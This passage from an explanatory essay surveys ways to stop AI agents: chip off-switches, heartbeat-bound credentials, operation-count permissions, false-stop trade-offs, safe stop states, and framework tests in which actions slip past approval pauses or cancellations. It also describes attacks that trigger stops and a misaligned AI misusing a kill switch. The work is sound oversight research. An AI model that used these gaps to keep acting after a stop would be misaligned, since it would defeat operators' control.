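All these stops assume the controller has some authority over the computers involved. If somebody has stolen the model or the machines, the only place left to act is the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch inside the specialised processors that run large models. This switch works more like the vacuum brake than any of the software stops do.

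Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. It also holds a usage allowance, a number that is zero when the chip powers up, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

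To get a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit. An old licence will not work, because it was signed for an old number. Since the block contains no secret, taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help to forge a licence.

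Petrie chose this arrangement for the same reason that favoured the automatic brake. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection, but withholding a licence needs no connection. The blocks are also independent, like the brake cylinders on a train, so an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

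The allowance counts operations, not time, so a powered but idle chip keeps whatever it has left. Petrie also suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre. Both choices suit the purpose of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but they make the chip a poor place to stop a single agent quickly, such as one that is emptying a bank account. Stopping the chip also halts every customer's work on it, yet the agent program often runs on an ordinary processor elsewhere, where any script it has already started will carry on.

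*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats, and proposes slowing the chip by degrees, as a driver could slow a train by applying the brake partially. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a milder form of licensing proposed by the research organisation RAND, in which a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

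Ansari's survey lists off-switches in chips among the ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari estimates that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that the new chips would then need about four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that has to resist attackers who disturb its power supply or read its secrets from the electricity it uses. Disturbing the power supply threatens every variant of Petrie's design, but reading secrets threatens only the variants that store one.

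Petrie concedes other difficulties. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a fault in a block could stop legitimate work. Each request for licences sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry the owners of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. The authoriser's signing keys would be a target, because someone who stole them could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would eventually disable every chip. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the security of such a system as an open research question, including the possibility that a misaligned AI could use the switch to shut down other AI systems.

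Older chips would remain outside the scheme for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts this but argues that governing new chips is enough to begin with, since they will gradually replace the old ones. It also points out that licensing does not require a constant connection, because a chip can check its licence offline and receive renewals by physical delivery.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political. Whoever controls the licences could switch off another country's computers, and few governments will buy chips on those terms. Nvidia has sided with the customers, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company fears that foreign buyers will lose trust in its products. Industry bodies have opposed even tracking chips.

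Legislation in the United States has moved towards tracking chips and away from kill switches. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* describes a version that would also have the government assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including a kill switch, and warns that building these in could give attackers new openings. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a provision that nothing in it requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's working, "such as a kill switch". By July 2026 a House committee had advanced a version, and the Senate's was likely to go into the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

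The closest mechanism in use today is a cloud company's power to suspend a customer's account, which Ansari rates as ready and already common. Someone at the company must act to suspend the account, and the suspension has no effect on machines the customer owns.

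## Setting the time limit and counting the cost of false stops

The rear coaches of a long train braked late because air took time to reach them through the brake pipe. At the speed the makers of the vacuum brake advertised, the air would take about three seconds to travel 600 metres. The cylinders then had to fill, and on the original equipment most of the air for this came through the driver's valve and along the same pipe.

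British engineers largely removed that second delay in the 1950s with the direct admission valve, which sits close to each vehicle's brake cylinder. *Direct admission valve*, a technical note on railcar equipment, explains that while the train runs, the whole inside of the valve is at 21 inches of vacuum and its air inlet is shut. When the driver brakes, a little air from the train pipe presses on a diaphragm, which opens the inlet and lets outside air straight into the cylinder. The air that applies the brakes no longer has to travel the length of the train, because the pipe only has to carry the pressure change that opens the valves. The note likens this to passing a message.

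That message still takes time to travel. RDSO's *Letter on Emergency Braking* (2023), from the research body of Indian Railways, reports trials of compressed-air brakes in which the pressure change travelled at 233 metres a second along a passenger train and 251 along a goods train. On a full-length train of either kind, about 600 metres, the last brake cylinder would begin to fill about 2.5 seconds after the driver applied the emergency brake. A train moving at 60 miles an hour covers 220 feet in that time. The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) points out that on American railways, too, the lag grows with the length of the train. Some railways there place extra locomotives partway along the train, which lets braking start from more than one point.

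A service that checks heartbeats itself is like a coach with a direct admission valve, because it can act locally. A message can usually cross the world in under a second, so most of the delay comes from how old the designer allows a heartbeat to be. A short limit stops a misbehaving agent quickly, but it also stops healthy agents whenever a few messages are lost.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the longest time an agent can still cause effects after its heartbeat has stopped. For the heartbeat-bound credentials described earlier, Deochake proves that it is at most

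$$W = L + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

where *L* is the age limit for a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest error between the clocks of the sender and the service.

The interval appears in the sum because the service counts age in whole periods. In the earlier example, with a 10-second interval and a 30-second limit, the service accepts the heartbeat from period 100 until 1,040 seconds. If the parent signs it at 1,000 seconds and immediately shuts down, the agent has 40 seconds left. If the parent shuts down at 1,009 seconds, that heartbeat is still its last, and the agent has 31 seconds left. If the service's clock is a second slow, the worst case becomes 41 seconds.

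Deochake compares the 40 seconds with the 3,600 that an agent may have left on an hour-long token under OAuth, a widely used web credential system. The window is 90 times shorter, but much of that gain comes from the numbers chosen. A certificate that lasts five minutes would reduce the ratio to 7.5, and a 40-second token would match the heartbeat. But with very short tokens, every agent has to keep fetching new ones from a central server, which heartbeats make unnecessary.

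The window also starts only when the heartbeat stops, which may be long after the trouble began. Deochake acknowledges that the total exposure is the time the operator takes to notice plus the window. If noticing takes five minutes, cutting the window from 40 seconds to 10 reduces the total from 340 seconds to 310, so the operator would do better to spend the effort on monitoring.

Clock error is usually small. Deochake puts it below a tenth of a second for computers that synchronise over a network, but an ordinary uncorrected quartz clock can drift by 1.7 seconds a day. After 18 days it could be 30 seconds slow, which would lengthen the window to 70 seconds. A fast clock makes the service refuse early.

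Rejecting heartbeats dated in the future helps expose a slow clock. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, every current heartbeat appears to be dated three periods ahead, so the service refuses honest agents and somebody investigates. Until then, an agent that had kept an older heartbeat could still use it to get through.

### Tests of the time limit

Deochake implemented the scheme in two programming languages and ran most of the tests on a single Apple workstation. With a two-second interval and a limit of three periods, the longest measured window was 7.8 seconds, compared with a calculated 8 seconds. With a ten-second interval, it was 39.2 seconds, compared with 40. In another test, a child agent received one heartbeat and then lost all contact with its parent. The service accepted that heartbeat for three further periods and refused it in the next, as the formula predicts.

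In one test, with a hierarchy of three levels, the service refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts the test as passed, and the excess is small enough to have come from the test program's own timing. A designer with a hard deadline should still leave some margin.

Deochake then tested the scheme in a sealed-off system with agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With hour-long tokens, the five workers mentioned earlier made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake watched after the program directing them shut down. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. With heartbeat-bound credentials, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, which was within the calculated limit of 20 seconds.

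A chart in the paper shows 175 calls beside a zero for heartbeats, but the zero counts only calls made after the window had closed. The fair comparison for this trial is 175 calls to 48, and 48 would be enough to delete a company's backups.

A further trial used 49 agents in four levels. When the top agent shut down, all the others lost access within 16 seconds, and the lowest level stopped no later than the levels above it. If each agent instead issued freshly dated heartbeats to the agents below until its own permission ran out, the windows would add up, and three levels with 40-second windows would take two minutes to stop. The lower agents would keep working after the top one had stopped, just as the rear of a long train keeps pushing after the front has braked.

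### From seconds to actions

The harm an agent can do in the window depends on how fast it works. A person clicking once a second can do 40 things in 40 seconds, while a program that makes 100 requests a second can do 4,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that credential systems designed for people have overlooked this. If an agent makes *v* requests a second and its lease lasts *T* seconds, the number of actions it can take after the controller withdraws permission is at most

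$$D_{\text{lease}} = v \times T$$

Parakhin's alternative is a permission that covers *n* operations. Once the agent has used them up, it has to ask for more, and the controller refuses if it has withdrawn permission. The agent can therefore take at most *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works. The chip licences described earlier use the same kind of allowance.

Parakhin tested four methods in a simulation, with no real agents or services. The simulation measures time in "ticks", which can stand for any length of time. In the main scenario, one agent performs 100 operations per tick, and the controller withdraws the agent's permission at the start.

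| Method | Calculated limit | Operations in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lease lasting 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its permission every 23 ticks, with a delay of 1 | 100 × 24 | 2,400 |
| Controller sends a stop message that takes 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Permission for 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The match is exact because the simulated agent works at a constant rate, so the program repeats the multiplication. This confirms the arithmetic but adds little evidence about real systems. The operation count did slightly worse than the lease in another scenario, where ten slower agents in a simulated bank made an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations with a limit of 60 each, and 29.9 with a lease. The count helps when agents are fast. In a third scenario, the count beat the lease by a factor of 184, but that lease could not expire because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation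 ran for 300.

An operation count has weaknesses of its own. The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions for 50 operations each can perform 500. Parakhin also notes that a hostile agent could choose its remaining operations to do the most damage. The count doesn't limit time, so an agent with 20 operations left could save them for a month. Something outside the agent has to do the counting, and if each service keeps its own count, the agent gets the full allowance at every service.

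Combining a count with a lease prevents an agent from using saved-up operations after the lease expires, because permission ends when either limit is reached. With a 40-second lease and an allowance of 50 operations, an agent performing 100 operations a second uses up its allowance in half a second. An agent that acts once a minute performs at most one operation before the lease expires.

But the fast agent is interrupted more often, because it has to renew twice a second and any network pause longer than half a second will stop it. Renewal also adds work. Parakhin estimates that 2 per cent of operations need an extra exchange with the controller when *n* is 50, and 10 per cent when *n* is 10. At *n* = 1 the agent has to ask every time, which would be intolerable for reading files but reasonable for deleting a database.

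### How often a healthy agent stops

Networks sometimes lose messages, and an agent that misses enough heartbeats in a row will stop even though nothing else is wrong. If each heartbeat has a probability *p* of getting lost, independently of the others, the average number of heartbeats before *k* losses in a row is

$$N = \frac{1 - p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

For small *p*, this is close to 1/*p*ᵏ. If 1 per cent of heartbeats are lost and an agent stops after three misses in a row, *N* is about 1.01 million. At one heartbeat every ten seconds, a single agent stops falsely about once in 117 days, so a company running 1,000 agents would have about 8.5 false stops a day.

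The service in Deochake's main example refuses only after four misses in a row, which lengthens the window from 30 seconds to 40. The following figures assume a ten-second interval, 1 per cent loss and accurate clocks.

| Misses before a stop | Exposure window | One agent stops falsely every | Among 1,000 agents | Actions in the window at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 28 hours | 855 a day | 2,000 |
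| 3 | 30 seconds | 117 days | 8.5 a day | 3,000 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 32 years | one in 12 days | 4,000 |

Each extra missed signal allowed before stopping adds ten seconds of exposure and makes false stops about a hundred times rarer. To choose the limit, a designer has to put a price on stray actions and false stops. If 1,000 agents each act once a second, the controller needs to stop them all once a year, a stray action costs £1 on average, and a false stop costs £20 of somebody's time, then stopping after three misses costs £30,000 a year in stray actions and about £62,000 in false stops. Stopping after four costs £40,000 and about £600. Waiting for a fifth adds another £10,000 in stray actions and saves at most about £600 in false stops, so four is the best choice at these prices.

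This calculation doesn't work if a single action could cost a very large amount, because an average of £1 doesn't reveal that risk. No practical time limit is short enough to guard against such an action, so it should require separate permission.

How much disruption a false stop causes depends largely on what it takes to restart the agent. If services merely refuse requests while the heartbeat is missing, the agent can usually continue when the next heartbeat arrives ten seconds later. If a watchdog has ended the program, somebody may have to rebuild hours of work. British railways weighed a similar trade-off in the 1950s. *Braking Systems* (1956), an article from the publisher Temple Press, judged vacuum and air brakes about equal except that the vacuum brake was slow to release. It concluded that goods trains with vacuum brakes throughout could run fast enough to more than make up for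 the slower starts.

Requiring heartbeats from two people, so that either can stop the agent, roughly doubles the false stops. With a limit of three missed heartbeats and 1 per cent loss, the 1,000 agents would have 17 false stops a day. Accepting a heartbeat from either person would almost eliminate false stops, but the agent would then stop only if both people stopped sending.

Deochake estimated the rate of false stops by simulating 100 agents over 100 ten-second intervals, with independent heartbeat losses. The simulated services wrongly refused 0.01 per cent of requests when 1 per cent of heartbeats were lost, 0.15 per cent at 10 per cent loss, and 1.24 per cent at 30 per cent loss. Deochake attributes the low rates to the rule of four misses.

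At 1 per cent loss, though, four misses in a row should cause about one refusal in 100 million, while the simulation had one in 10,000. No agent in that run missed more than one heartbeat in a row. The refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and so had nothing to show the service. Allowing for these refusals gives 0.01, 0.12 and 1.20 per cent for the three loss rates, close to the published figures. If this explanation is right, having each agent wait for a heartbeat before starting work would prevent most of the false refusals at ordinary loss rates.

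Heartbeats signed in advance also reduce false stops. With three held in reserve, the rate of false refusals at 10 per cent loss fell from 0.15 to 0.01 per cent. But because these heartbeats can still be used after the parent is gone, the window grows from 40 seconds to 70, unless the services receive notice over the network that the old key is no longer valid. A grace period works in much the same way, and each extra period allowed adds one interval to the window.

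A better way to reduce these false stops is to send heartbeats more often. With a heartbeat every five seconds and a stop after eight misses, the window is still 40 seconds, but by the formula an agent would stop falsely once in 1.6 billion years. Sending heartbeats to 1,000 agents at this rate takes only about 34 kilobytes a second.

### When every agent stops at once

The figure of 1.6 billion years without a 40-second fault is unrealistic because it assumes that losses are independent. In practice, heartbeats for a whole fleet of agents may come from one program, on one machine, through one network provider. If that program is down for a minute, every agent misses every heartbeat in that minute, whether six or sixty were due. Frequent heartbeats protect against scattered losses, but an outage still causes a false stop if it lasts longer than the time limit.

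An average doesn't show whether false stops are scattered or simultaneous. One such outage a year would cause 1,000 false stops, about a third as many as scattered losses cause in a year in the three-miss example. The scattered stops come to 8.5 a day, which one person can put right in about 43 minutes, at five minutes each. Putting right 1,000 simultaneous stops takes 83 hours of work, and everything the agents were doing is halted in the meantime.

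Deochake touched on this in a second simulation, where 100 agents passed heartbeats to one another at random. When each agent forwarded them to only three others, about 11 agents were in parts of the network that no heartbeat could reach, and services wrongly refused 10.8 per cent of requests at every rate of loss. Forwarding to five others removed the problem, so the layout of the connections mattered more than the quality of each one. Deochake says simultaneous failures across several data centres have not been tested on real infrastructure.

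On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden peak in confirmation requests created a backlog, so some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far less traffic to handle.

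SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car.

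Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned of the danger if robotaxis lost contact with their remote staff in an earthquake or a fire. Some cars may have lost their connection, but Waymo blames the backlog. The case is therefore better evidence about an overloaded controller than about a missing signal.

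Overload can build up quickly. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will take 15 minutes to reach. A company whose AI agents need a person's approval for unusual actions has the same problem, because one unusual event can make all of them ask at once. Waymo addressed this by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could decide for themselves more often, which means fewer stops and less human checking.

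An outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan looks more like a lost signal, though the cause is less certain. Late on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected and that the police blamed a "system failure" still under investigation. EVMagz, a motoring site, reported that some had stopped on elevated highways and that the company's customer service staff spoke of network abnormalities. Passengers were stuck for hours. Nobody was hurt, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind.

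TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who suspected a fault, either in communication with the company's servers or in the driving software, that could have triggered a "safe stop" in each car. They thought the designers may not have allowed enough for the effect on traffic of many cars stopping at once. Other drivers can steer round one stopped taxi, but a hundred can block a city's main roads even if each has followed its instructions correctly.

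Besides disrupting traffic that night, the stop led Apollo Go to suspend its service across Wuhan and China to stop issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A designer who counts only the minutes lost will underestimate the harm of stopping a whole fleet.

Some of this is avoidable. Sending heartbeats by two routes helps if the routes are separate, but two network providers may rent the same cable or depend on the same power station. Dividing the agents into groups, each with its own heartbeat program, keeps one program's failure from stopping them all. Each agent should also wait a random time before reconnecting after an outage, or they will all contact the restored program at once and may bring it down again.

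Separate groups also make deliberate stops more precise. In June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. An operator that can only stop everything at once will hesitate to do so for a small problem.

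Time limits can also differ by action. An agent that loses its heartbeat might keep permission to read public documents for an hour but lose permission to make payments after 40 seconds. A short outage would then interrupt only the work that could do serious damage.

### Stops that somebody triggers on purpose

Anyone who can interrupt the heartbeat can stop the agents, without stealing a key or forging a signature. An attacker could flood the network with enough traffic to block heartbeats for 40 seconds, or move a service's clock forward by a minute, which makes every heartbeat look too old. Deochake's security analysis leaves out flooding attacks. They are a particular worry where a company uses agents to watch for intruders, because an intruder would try to stop those agents first. Such agents should have a separate channel for their heartbeats, and perhaps a longer time limit in exchange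 for narrower powers.

Deochake's scheme also has a heartbeat that a parent can broadcast to shut its children down tidily. This heartbeat carries a fixed number instead of the current period. If the operator later restarts the parent with the same key, anybody who recorded the message could replay it and stop the children again. A new key at each restart would prevent this.

Railways faced the problem of unwanted stops as soon as they let passengers use the brake. Where the alarm worked the vacuum brake directly, any passenger could stop an express out of grievance or mischief. Perez makes the same point about the stop button on an escalator. Someone may press it without cause, and the sudden stop may injure riders.

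Even a passenger with a good reason may stop a train in the wrong place. If someone has collapsed, an ambulance crew can reach them far sooner at a station than in a tunnel or on a viaduct. In a fire, a tunnel may be the worst place to stop, and frightened passengers may climb down onto a line where other trains are still running. On London Underground and many other modern railways, an alarm used between stations therefore alerts the driver without applying the brakes. The driver can usually talk to the passenger and normally carries on to the next platform. If the train is still leaving a station when the alarm sounds, it stops there because help is close by.

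The railways made this change only to the alarm. If a modern train divides, it still brakes automatically, wherever it is. A passenger's alarm is one person's judgement that something is wrong, and the driver can check it. When a train divides, the rear half has no driver, and there may be no time to check anything.

The same division works for AI agents. A user's complaint or a warning from monitoring software can go to the controller, who investigates and decides whether to withhold the heartbeat. Loss of the heartbeat should stop the agent automatically. But the San Francisco blackout showed how easily the people who answer such requests can fall behind. Each complaint or warning therefore needs a deadline, after which the heartbeat stops unless the controller has replied.

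## Choosing the state in which the agent should stop

A designer also has to decide what state the agent should stop in. Lawmakers have mostly left this open. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely explain what counts as safe. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified what an operator must preserve when stopping a system.

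A train standing still with its brakes on is safe almost anywhere, so the makers of the vacuum brake could largely ignore the question of which state to stop in. There are exceptions, since a parked train can roll away and a burning train may stop where a fire is especially dangerous.

### Brakes that leak off

While an automatic vacuum brake is on, air slowly seeps past the seals into the vacuum chamber above each piston, and only a working ejector can remove it. On an 18-inch piston, each inch of vacuum lost reduces the force by about 125 pounds. If a chamber starts with 20 inches and loses an inch every ten minutes, the force falls from about 2,500 pounds to 1,750 in the first hour. Eventually the pressure equalizes, the piston sinks, and the brake releases. Crews therefore screw down hand brakes, which don't depend on a vacuum, on any train they leave standing.

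Compressed-air brakes have the same weakness, since air leaks out of them as readily as it leaks into vacuum brakes. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other vehicles, and left one locomotive running. That locomotive's compressor maintained the pressure in the locomotives' own air brakes.

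Railway rules required hand brakes that could hold the train on their own, and a test to confirm that they did. The engineer did the test with the locomotive air brakes still on, so it showed only that the hand brakes and air brakes together would hold the train. The Board concluded that the train had needed hand brakes on at least 17 vehicles, and possibly as many as 26.

Shortly before midnight, somebody reported a fire on the running locomotive. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, which stopped the compressor. Over the next hour or so the air leaked away. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll and reached 65 miles an hour before it derailed in the middle of the town. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

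Every car on the train also had an automatic brake, which should come on when pressure falls in the brake pipe. The engineer had released these brakes before the test, as the Board's full *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains. A parted hose would have applied the brakes again at once, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly for the valves to respond.

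A similar combination occurred in January 2012, when a crew left coal cars in a siding near Hanlon, Alberta, with one hand brake on instead of the required two. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Insufficient Brakes Applied to Cars Placed in a Siding* describes how the air brake bled off and the cars rolled away, causing a collision that seriously injured a member of a train's crew.

An agent's stop can wear off in the same way. A gate may keep its list of cancelled runs in memory and lose it when it restarts. A watchdog may end the agent program, but the machine may start it again after a routine reboot. Or an administrator may switch off a server for a good reason, as the firefighters did, without knowing that a program on it was keeping an agent stopped. The software counterpart of a hand brake is a stop that doesn't depend on anything continuing to run, such as a deleted key,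 a closed account, or a cancellation written to disk that the gate must read before it admits anything. A service that requires fresh heartbeats also qualifies.

### A fire in a tunnel

In May 1962, a goods train in Tokyo passed a red signal and derailed, and a passenger train ran into it. The derailment and collision injured 25 people. Passengers then climbed down and walked along the neighbouring track. Almost six minutes later, another train, which nobody had stopped, ran into them and the wreckage. The accident killed 160 people. According to Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, an entry in a Japanese database of engineering failures, the national railway had previously told staff not to stop trains unless they absolutely had to, but after the disaster it told them to stop trains as soon as any accident happened.

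Seven years later, a sleeping-car express caught fire inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) reconstructs the incident, mainly from newspapers of the time. The manual required the driver to stop on the spot, but the driver judged that stopping in the tunnel would hamper both the escape and the firefighting, and kept going while the crew moved passengers away from the burning vehicle. The train stopped 300 metres beyond the exit, about seven minutes after the conductor had found the fire, and the fire brigade put it out. None of the 500 people on board was hurt. The railway disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

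In November 1972 a dining car caught fire in the same tunnel, and this time the driver obeyed the manual and stopped, more than five kilometres from the nearer end. The crew tried fire extinguishers, then tried to uncouple the burning car. After about half an hour they decided to drive out, but the power failed at 1.52 in the morning, and the controllers refused to restore it for fear of electrocuting people on the track. Carbon monoxide killed 30 people, and 714 were injured. Hisamune and Nakayama count the earlier driver's punishment among the reasons this driver stopped.

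They estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes. Comparing two fires is not a controlled test, and the earlier fire was easier to deal with because it began in a generator car near the front with no passengers in it. But the tunnel had no equipment for clearing smoke, and smoke caused all the deaths, so the estimate is hard to dismiss. The railway accepted the point and withdrew the first driver's punishment. As Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* also records, it changed the manual so that a burning train should leave a tunnel before stopping. According to Hisamune and Nakayama, the new rule applies if the train can run.

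A burning train can't always get out of a tunnel before it stops. In November 1996 a lorry shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. The driver followed the policy of continuing to the far end, until a warning of a serious fault forced a stop 19 kilometres in. Everyone survived by reaching the separate service tunnel. Four years later, a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria melted its hydraulic lines. The falling pressure applied the brakes, as designed, 600 metres inside a steep tunnel, and also disabled the doors. The fire and its fumes killed 155 people.

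The rule therefore also needs to cover a train that has already stopped in the wrong place. After a train filled with smoke in a tunnel on Hokkaido, Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reported that Japan's railway companies all told drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges, but had no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped there.

An agent can stop at a dangerous point, as a train can stop in a tunnel. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records from one server to another, it may leave neither server with a complete set. The designer can shorten the period of risk, for instance by keeping the old server in use until the new one is complete. Where that is impossible, someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent may finish the move after it loses the signal, and what happens if it can't.

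### Cutting the power, or stopping first

Factory engineers have standard terms for this choice. According to Schneider Electric's summary of the rules, a category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once and lets it come to rest uncontrolled. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* compares this to pulling the plug and waiting. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it brakes and loses it once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is controlled and leaves the power on afterwards.

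A heavy robot arm may coast or sag if its power is cut, so a controlled stop using its motors can be faster. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an ABB robot controller, gives the default setting as category 1, in which the motors stop the arm and the controller removes their power after about one second. The time limit matters because a controlled stop depends on the machine's control system, which may be the part that has failed.

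According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A machine holding still under power could move again if its controls failed. Many "pause" buttons for AI agents leave the agent program in a similar state, waiting but still holding all its credentials. For an agent, the equivalent of category 0 is to refuse every request from the moment the heartbeat expires. For category 1, it is to allow a short list of closing steps for a fixed time, then refuse everything.

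A drone that loses its radio link can't use category 0, because it would fall. The owner of a small drone can usually choose in advance whether it should hover, land on the spot or return to its takeoff point. A common default is to climb to a set height, fly straight home and land. This works well in open country, but not if a building on the way is taller than the set height, or if the owner took off from a boat that has since moved. Landing at once is a poor choice over water. Hovering lasts only as long as the battery, so it postpones the problem, as a leaking brake does. Operators of large drones in shared airspace generally tell air traffic controllers the lost-link route before the flight, so that the controllers can keep other aircraft away from it.

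None of these plans requires the drone to work out why the link failed. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors, had a plan that depended on identifying the type of collision. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over to the kerb. The taxi did so with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

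Pulling over is usually sensible, since taxis that stall in traffic lanes block the road, as they did in San Francisco and Wuhan. But whether it is safe after a collision depends on the software correctly identifying what happened, and this taxi's software had not. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. An agent's closing steps carry the same risk if the model chooses them, because whatever led somebody to withhold the heartbeat may also distort that choice. The steps should depend on a few facts that other software can check, such as whether a payment has gone through.

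### What happens when an agent framework stops

Most developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that usually lets them pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel the run, or give it a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether anything could still take effect after such a stop in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

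The main tests used no AI model. Khan wrote tiny workflows in which only the stop varied, and each one logged when an action took effect. The four failures therefore came from the framework, not from a model's choices.

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | The run pauses for approval, but another action in the same step goes ahead | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
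| Repeated action | An action completed before the pause happens again when the run resumes | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancellation orphan | The run shows as cancelled, and a tool then finishes its work anyway | All six, though only with some types of tool in most of them |
| Timeout zombie | The time limit passes, the caller learns of it, and the action takes effect afterwards | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

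CrewAI has no approval step before an action, only a review afterwards. When an action ran past its time limit, CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, so the action was not left running after the report. OpenAI's framework did better. It does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem while writing the program.

The sibling leak is the most serious because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. These frameworks can run several actions in parallel in one step, and a request for approval suspends only its own branch, so the neighbouring actions have already happened by the time the operator clicks "reject". Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find the limits of the leak. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect during it, while none of the 331 parallel actions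 due in later steps did. LangGraph therefore finishes the current step and starts no new ones. That is an acceptable stopped state if somebody has chosen it, but nobody had here, and Khan found no framework whose documentation warned of the leak.

Khan then let AI models make the requests. Four models each did 300 runs of tasks likely to cause the leak, such as deleting something after looking it up. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The test program put the sensitive action on a branch beside the approval pause, so the leak was certain whenever a model requested that action together with others. The experiment therefore measured how often models make such combined requests.

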